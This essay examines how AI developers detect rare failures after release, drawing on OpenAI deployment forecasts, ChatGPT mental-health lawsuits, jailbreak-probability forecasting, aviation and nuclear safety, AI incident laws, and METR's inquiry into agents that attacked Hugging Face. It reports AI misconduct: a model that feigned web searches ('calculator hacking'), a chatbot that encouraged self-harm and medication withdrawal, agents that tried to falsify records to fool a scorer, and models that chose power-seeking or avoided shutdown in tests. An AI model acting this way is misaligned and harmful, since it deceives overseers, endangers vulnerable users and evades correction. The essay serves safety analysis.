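AI developers replace their models faster than most makers of safety-critical software. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), examined four successive ChatGPT models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. Its results suggest that starting from zero with each new model would be too strict for familiar faults. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the study compared an elaborate forecast for a new model, GPT-5.4, with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The elaborate forecast was no better overall,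 partly because many rates had hardly changed.

However, GPT-5.1, an earlier model in the series, had introduced a fault that nobody was tracking. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The models before it had shown no sign of this fault. Evidence from older models seems to apply reasonably well to faults that a new model inherits, but it cannot cover faults that the new model introduces.

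### When scale helps

Heavy use can reveal a failure that is rare per use, even if the model is deployed only briefly. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100 million tasks. A test of a million tasks before release has a 1% chance of revealing it. After release, at a billion tasks a day, the mistake happens about ten times a day, and the chance of a day without one is about 1 in 22,000. Even if users and monitors recognise only one mistake in a hundred, the developer will receive a report about every ten days.

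Heavy use also helps the developer check that a repair has worked. To be confident that the failure rate has fallen, the developer needs 300 million tasks without a mistake. At a billion tasks a day, this takes about seven hours if the developer can spot every mistake, or a month if it spots only one in a hundred. For a fault like this, a company with a billion tasks a day can learn in weeks what a company with 10,000 tasks a day would need many lifetimes to learn. This is the strongest argument for releasing AI widely, provided that people can tolerate ten such mistakes a day in the meantime.

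Some faults, however, appear only under conditions that arise about once a decade. A model might, for example, give ruinous advice during a banking panic. If developers replace each model after six months, the chance that the conditions arise during one model's life is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Even if ten successive models all inherited the fault, there would be a 61% chance that the conditions never arose during their five years of use. To show by waiting that such a failure happens less than once a decade, the developer would need about 30 years without one.

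When a banking panic comes, everyone using the model encounters the fault in the same week. The large user base has then given no warning and has multiplied the damage. Developers can and should simulate a panic, but a simulation covers only the conditions that someone has thought of, and trial and error is supposed to help with the ones nobody has thought of.

### Chatbot users in crisis

Mental health crises affect a small share of ChatGPT users but a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, the second figure amounts to 1.2 million people every week.

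Both figures count people who showed these signs, whether ChatGPT responded well or badly, so neither is a failure rate. The figures are also uncertain because looking for something rare produces many false alarms, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 of whom are in crisis, it will correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so only about one flag in eight will be right.

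It is harder still to tell how many deaths the chatbot causes. The World Health Organization counts roughly 720,000 suicides a year worldwide. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 70,000 of them do so each year without any influence from ChatGPT. If the chatbot raised that number by 1%, nobody could see the 700 additional deaths a year in the total. Investigators will find disturbing conversations among so many users, but they still will not know how many of the deaths would have happened anyway.

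People outside the company noticed the problem first. OpenAI's executives received puzzling emails from users in March 2025, and bereaved families later found conversations that the company had not acted on. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 and produced chat logs in which, they said, ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to Raine's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

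OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the company's main repair to 3 October 2025. With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company trained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional care. It also moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

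OpenAI estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in ordinary use by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, though even these experts agreed with one another about which replies were good only 71% to 77% of the time. On more than 1,000 hard test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the new model met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version of GPT-5 released that August. OpenAI presumably had not known how badly the August version did, because it was only then building the tests.

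Four more families filed wrongful-death suits in November 2025, and further deaths followed in 2026, including that of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, in February. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after she died, so the fix at step five came too late for her. The company called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available.

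Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after both the October repair and the withdrawal of GPT-4o. His parents say he had been using ChatGPT to explore Stoic philosophy and that over three months it led him towards nihilism. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they also say that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced two other suits at the same time, from users who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis over several months.

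Such cases cannot show that the repair failed, because a 65% reduction leaves 35% of the unsatisfactory replies, and with hundreds of millions of users, some of those will reach people in danger. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the reduction was as large as OpenAI estimated, since they learn about the tragedies without having access to the company's record of conversations.

By October 2026, OpenAI faced lawsuits from the eight states, one from Florida and dozens from private parties. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, particularly to how it interacts with young people, and to make the company pay penalties and damages and give up profits. The sums could be large. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook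 and Instagram, had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. In August 2026, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, has questioned whether those protections work as intended. The claims made by the states and by the Wan and Habib families remain unproven.

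Commercial feedback eventually worked here, at least in part. OpenAI's chatbot had enough users for journalists and lawyers to find a pattern in the harm, which they might never have found among the users of a small chatbot. But OpenAI's main fix came more than six months after the first emails.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A developer may not have to wait for a rare failure if it can measure how close a model comes to one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal nine thousand times and a dangerous answer once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them, so a tester who asks each question once would miss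 most of those that can produce a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used these hidden probabilities to forecast failures at a larger scale. They call the chance that a given query produces a given bad behaviour its "elicitation probability". Most queries have a minute one, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. The forecast takes three steps:

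1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set, by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to a much larger number of queries.

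The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under this method it should shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce a bad answer about once in 30,000 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 2,400. The developer can therefore forecast failures even when no query in the test has produced a bad answer.

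Queries differ in how likely they are to produce a failure, so the chance of at least one failure in n queries becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces one. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce a failure.

They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all forecasts of the worst query's risk, the method's estimate was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries instead of extreme ones. The method also gave useful forecasts of how often models would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, though only in multiple-choice questions.

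A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten is still far better than the false reassurance of a test that finds no failures. The method has more serious limits. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, but the step from a test to public use can be much larger. With ten data points, a forecast is also sensitive to which queries are in the test. Most importantly, they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they discover what a model can do, and attackers adapt deliberately. The tester also has to name the bad behaviour in advance.

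Angell and colleagues carried out the first step with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition needed. They used importance sampling, which meant altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampling from the altered model, and then correcting for the alteration mathematically. They also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

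To make the test queries more realistic, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast the rate after release. For most categories, the forecast was within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2, apparently because the simulation did not reproduce the real working environment closely enough.

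Their method can also reveal faults that nobody has named in advance. In hindsight, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. But it can only find failures that occur in the sample. Their example is a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the formula for independent uses, a simulation of a million conversations has a 10% chance of including it. With a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. Replaying old conversations also doesn't help much when a new model can do things that nobody could ask of the old one, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

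All these methods address failures that occur in a small fraction of uses. A fault that only a banking panic can trigger may have an elicitation probability of zero in every recorded conversation.

### When failures come together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but failures in copies of the same AI model are often far from independent. Suppose that 1,000 copies each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about one copy fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they all fail from one shared cause, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but a hospital or a bank could cope much more easily with the independent failures.

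A shared cause also makes a record without failures misleading. In 100 days, the 1,000 copies complete 100,000 days of work, and there is a 90% chance that none of them fails. A developer who counted each copy's day as separate evidence would apply the rule of three and conclude that the failure rate was below 3 in 100,000. The true rate is 1 in 1,000, more than 30 times that bound. The developer has observed only 100 independent days, which support an upper bound no lower than 3%.

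Software failures often share a cause. An OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached all its users within two days. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. A fault in shared software can cause this behavior in every car in the fleet, so it can endanger far more children than one careless driver. Insurers also worry about facing thousands of claims at once.

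Adding a second system to check the first helps only if the two fail on different cases. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers working separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot assume such backups fail independently, and that proving it would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. Developers who use one AI model to monitor another have the same difficulty, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

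A low average error rate also gives little protection if the errors occur where they do the most harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside a company is safe. The argument combines a limit on the share of the agent's actions that are wrong with a claim that so few wrong actions could not cause unacceptable harm. If the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes about ten errors. Ten errors are acceptable if serious sabotage would take 500 false results, but not if one piece of malicious code would be enough.

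Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as it could, because the agent might be choosing its errors. They also warn that errors could add up across copies of the agent if the copies coordinate, so they plan to isolate each run and wipe the computers afterwards. They accept that the argument works only where serious harm takes many bad actions, because a limit on the average is not enough when one action can be catastrophic.

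A model can make more errors in dangerous situations without intending to. OpenAI found long conversations about self-harm particularly challenging for its models, and users in crisis may talk to a chatbot for months. Attackers also search for errors. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may appear only once in ten million ordinary requests, but someone who finds it can reuse it right away and share it with others. Their requests would barely change the average error rate because they would be a tiny part of the traffic.

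## How aviation and nuclear power learn from rare accidents

Airliners crash too rarely for testing to show how safe they are, yet flying has become steadily safer for more than fifty years as people have learned from failures. This is why optimists such as Decker compare AI to aviation. But competition for passengers accounts for only part of the improvement. Most of the rest came from laws and shared institutions that help people notice rare failures, find their causes and spread the fixes.

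Worldwide, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The risk has halved roughly every decade. Arnold Barnett, who led the study, credits technology, training and the work of official bodies, though the study did not test these explanations.

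Fatal accidents have also become rarer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The eight fatal accidents in 2025, among 38.7 million flights, killed 394 people on board. More than three-quarters of them died in two crashes, so deaths in a single year are a poor measure of the trend.

Passengers can do little to reward safer airlines because they cannot tell which ones are safer. An airline with 200,000 flights a year and an average record would have a fatal accident about once every 28 years, while an airline of the same size that was twice as dangerous would have one about every 14 years. Passengers comparing the two over five years would probably see no fatal accident at either. When a crash happens, passengers may not react much. In a 1988 study of American crashes, the economists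 Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a fatal accident cost the airline's shareholders about 1% of the company's value on average. They found little or no effect on demand before the government deregulated fares in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards.

### What did the correcting

No institution is needed to notice a plane crash, because the aircraft is missing and the airline has a list of everyone on board. Neither customers nor lawmakers deserve credit for this, and few AI failures are as obvious.

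Tracing the cause is harder, because a crash often destroys the evidence and kills the witnesses. In the 1950s David Warren, a scientist at an Australian government laboratory, proposed a device that would record pilots' voices and instrument readings and survive the impact. Australian officials showed little interest, and pilots disliked the idea of being recorded. Australia made voice recorders compulsory only after a judge investigating a 1960 crash in Queensland recommended them. The United States had already required large airliners to carry a simpler flight data recorder from 1958, and passengers played no direct part in either country's decision.

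The recordings are most useful to investigators who have no reason to protect anyone. Under the Chicago Convention, an international treaty, the country where an accident happens must investigate it, and the only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975, partly because the department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and might have to investigate its own mistakes. Manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to the board's investigations, but their lawyers and insurers may not take part. The law also bars anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Lawsuits proceed separately from the investigation, and companies can still owe large damages.

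However, IATA found that countries had completed the reports the convention requires for only 63% of accidents between 2019 and 2023. The share was lower in Africa, at 19%, and Africa also had the highest accident rate in 2025. But the former Soviet states in IATA's list had the highest completion rate, 81%, and the second-highest accident rate. Completing reports is evidently not enough to make a region's airlines safe, though it may still help airlines elsewhere that fly the same aircraft.

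Accident investigations also begin too late for the victims. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no means of warning TWA's.

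Through its own feedback loop, United had noticed, traced and corrected the error before anyone died, but the correction did not go beyond the company. The FAA responded in 1975 with a national programme for reporting near misses. It realised that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so it asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to run the programme. According to NASA, the FAA supplied the money and the immunity while NASA set the policy.

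The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Analysts remove names from each report, look for hazards and send alerts to people who can act on them. The FAA offers people who report their own mistakes protection from fines and from losing their licences, but not if they broke the law deliberately or had an accident. The system has collected more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs, and are more useful for understanding why somebody made a mistake.

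Airlines also run their own reporting schemes, which can better suit each company's own problems. But NASA warns that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and that fear of liability can distort its investigations. Competition can therefore weaken the kind of reporting that would have saved the TWA passengers.

Aviation companies themselves lobbied for the 1926 American law that introduced certification, the government's approval of an aircraft before it enters service. They thought that a frightened public would not fly until the government enforced safety standards. Passengers' fear gave the whole industry a reason to want a law, because a careful manufacturer could not calm the public while its careless competitors' aircraft kept crashing.

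Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders every operator of that type to inspect, repair or stop flying it. Other countries' regulators usually follow. A careful airline might have made the repair anyway, but a directive also binds airlines that would rather wait. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct every copy much faster, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering chatbot, but it cannot correct a competitor's model with the same fault.

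### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

This system applied in full to the 737 MAX, yet two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to MCAS, software Boeing had added to push the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too steeply. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it was not too high, and the pilots could not recover.

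The first crash also followed a near miss. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, the evening before. An extra pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew disabled the system and landed. They recorded some of the symptoms in the maintenance log but not the most alarming ones, and the aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610.

After the crash, the regulator, the FAA, identified the problem quickly. On 7 November 2018, according to FlightGlobal, it issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond if the aircraft's automatic controls kept pushing the nose down. By then it had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. In December, its engineers estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged. According to a report by the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee, they predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes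 and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years, even with the directive in force, in a fleet that they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Its decision is easier to understand after a rough calculation, because the 15 crashes assumed that nobody would fix MCAS for 30 years, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the whole period, the estimate amounts to one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years:

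4,800 × 30 / 15 = 9,600

At a rate of one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, some 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate about 233 aircraft-years and have a 2.4% chance of another crash. That was a high risk for a single fault, even if it might have made waiting look tolerable. At ten flying hours a day, the rate is equivalent to one crash in 35 million flight hours, nearly thirty times what designers aim for.

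The estimate also depended heavily on a guess about how pilots would respond. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds, amid what House Transportation Committee chairman Peter DeFazio called a "cacophony" of alarms. If only 90 out of 100 had responded correctly, the risk would have been ten times as high, and the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in five. Boeing had reason to doubt the guess, because in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about the test.

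The loop therefore broke at step five, where somebody makes a fix and checks that it works. The FAA had noticed the failure, traced it to MCAS, and had a forecast of what would happen next. But until the new software was ready, the only fix in force was a reminder to pilots, and nobody had checked whether ordinary crews could follow it in the time they had. In February 2019, an FAA safety official described the first crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". An internal FAA review drafted the same month concluded that Boeing had broken no rules in certifying MCAS. The second crash happened before the new software was ready, so step six failed too.

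Boeing's customers had made matters worse. Airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training. In 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new 737s interchangeably. Across Southwest's orders, the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that regulators might demand more certification work and training if they presented MCAS as a new function. Three months after the first crash, Boeing was still proposing that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it.

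Airlines kept buying the MAX after the first crash, taking delivery of nearly 150 more before the second and bringing the fleet to 387. Boeing initially blamed the foreign pilots, according to MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, and anyone who believed this had little reason to avoid the aircraft.

After the second crash, regulators in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for doing so, but changed its mind the next day after Boeing showed it how closely the two flights' paths matched. The most useful protection in those days was that other countries' regulators did not have to wait for the FAA. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. A loss of that size could have motivated the company, but it came after the second crash.

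### Learning from almost no accidents

Nuclear power has much less experience to learn from than aviation. The world's civil reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and only three accidents have melted the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the industry learned only from such accidents, it would have about one per generation to learn from.

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean it had closed, wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

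As with TWA Flight 514, there had been a warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the cooling. Their reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged his company in early 1978 to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had still not done so when the accident happened more than a year later.

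American plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to stop this from happening again. INPO collects reports of faults from every plant and sends the lessons to the others. Every couple of years, it also sends a team that includes staff from other plants to inspect each site. The teams look for excellence as well as compliance with regulations. INPO then grades each plant and reveals the grades to a gathering of the industry's chief executives, but not to the public.

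In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why the owners accepted this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant might turn the public and the government against all of them. A well-run company could lose its investment because of a badly run one in another state, so each owner had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants. Since they mostly sold electricity in separate territories, they could help one another without losing customers.

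Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a report condemning its management, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that the industry's self-regulation depended partly on having the NRC behind it.

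American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s it did so once a year or not at all. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also imposed many new requirements after 1979 and owners lose money whenever a reactor is idle. It is similarly hard to say how much IATA's safety audit reduces airline accidents. Airlines that had passed the audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest, but safer airlines may be more willing to undergo it.

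American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a shared safety and environmental code, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, damaged all their reputations. The code originally had no outside inspections and no real penalties. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. Their shared reputation gave the companies a reason to promise better conduct, but nuclear power seems to have improved because of inspectors and a credible threat.

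Nuclear regulators also learn from near misses. Since 1979, the NRC has estimated how likely each serious fault was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, a risk that a count of accidents would have missed. However, the method can only assess faults that someone has found, and both INPO and the NRC had missed the corrosion for years.

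### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

AI companies have some of the same reasons as nuclear operators to care about one another's conduct. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all, and most people would not distinguish carefully between developers. Companies also use similar training methods, so a failure at one may point to a similar problem in the others' models. In 2023, four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have since agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but it does not inspect its members or grade them in front of their rivals.

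The differences are probably more important. AI companies compete for the same customers, so one can gain from another's failure, much as Waymo pulled ahead when Cruise lost its licence. A detailed account of how a model went wrong may also reveal how the company trained it. The owners of American nuclear plants were a fixed group, because joining it took billions of dollars and a licence. AI developers work in several countries, and some publish their models for anyone to run, so a club of the leading companies could not police everyone whose accident might harm its members.

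A serious accident might change AI companies' view of the risk, as Three Mile Island changed the view of nuclear plant owners. Until then, an AI company that expects lenient treatment from governments has little reason to let its rivals inspect it. There is also no AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that could shut down a developer when peer pressure fails.

### What AI companies must report

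Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents. As of late 2026, the main laws differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must act.

| Rules | What companies must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
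| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2 to 15 days, once the rules apply |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
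| American aviation, for comparison | Accidents and listed serious incidents | The NTSB | Immediately |

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The reporting deadline is shortest for infrastructure disruption, at two days, and is ten days for a death. High-risk systems include those that companies use to select job applicants or control parts of a power grid. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must already report serious incidents.

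This definition excludes near misses, because it requires that someone or something was harmed. The voluntary code comes closer to covering them, since companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies itself out of the company's control.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It covers four kinds of incident:

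- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

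Only deception by a model can qualify as a critical safety incident without anyone having come to harm. A company that discovered a theft of model weights would not have to report it as one if nobody had been hurt yet. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition that included thefts of weights, failures of controls and other events that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of disaster. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's but kept the shorter deadline.

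OpenAI's incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, shows how much room for interpretation these definitions leave. Nobody was killed or injured, so in California the incident would probably have to qualify as deception. The agents did look for ways to falsify records of their actions, but mainly to fool the program they believed would score them. A company could argue about whether this subverted its own controls or showed a greater risk of catastrophe. In aviation, the NTSB's list settles many such questions in advance. For example, an airline must report a flight control malfunction even if the aircraft lands safely.

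There is also no national AI counterpart to NASA's confidential reporting system. California protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, and it lets the public report critical safety incidents. But an engineer who has made a harmless mistake and wants others to learn from it needs a neutral organisation that will remove the names and tell other companies what happened, without punishing anyone.

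### Who investigates

None of these laws creates an independent board to explain serious AI incidents to the public. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and American state officials can seek penalties for breaches of the reporting laws. These are mainly enforcement powers, like the FAA's. The company itself usually does most of the investigation.

The nearest thing to an outside inquiry came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. The two agreed on seven questions on 29 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The questions covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, what they had done and why, whether they had hidden their actions or worked together, and, at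 OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

METR's scope excluded several questions that a crash investigator would consider central: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent it from happening again. METR could help with step three of the loop by describing what the agents had done, but it could not trace the behaviour to its origin or check the fix at step five.

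Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR thought this access set an excellent precedent.

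The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data. They also could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deception by these agents, though it noticed none.

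METR took no payment, but it used an estimated $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. If METR thought OpenAI had removed something important, it could say so in a statement at the front. METR reported no important omissions beyond those it described in the text.

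METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. It said this concern had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because it can compel companies to produce evidence and does not need an airline's invitation to investigate.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive, and wanted the company to grant the kind of access the NTSB has, or legislators to require it for incidents above a certain severity. METR also wants more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants companies to track incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations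 of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and study their training data. METR has already listed 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as fabricating results, escaping from a test or doing things that users did not want. An AI investigation board would therefore have plenty of incidents to study before any disaster, provided that companies had to hand over the evidence.

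## Harm that appears after the product has changed

Accident investigators usually start with an event and a date. Slow harms often provide neither. A medicine can injure people so gradually that the first patient falls ill years after taking it, when millions of others have taken it too. The latency of such a harm, from the act that causes it to the moment when people can trace it, has three parts:

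1. the time until the harm occurs;
2. the time until someone notices it;
3. the time until someone traces it to the product.

Different measures shorten different parts of the delay between a harm's cause and its discovery. Nobody can make a tumour that takes 20 years to grow appear sooner, but a doctor who sees one may find its cause in months if the patient's records are good.

### Three models later

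Suppose that an AI model harms some of its users, but nobody can trace the harm until 18 months after the model's release. If the developer replaces its model every six months, the first signal arrives with the third successor, a year after the developer withdrew the harmful model.

These intervals are realistic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT that October. If the model caused harm on its first day that took 18 months to discover, people would learn of it in October 2027, a year after the planned removal.

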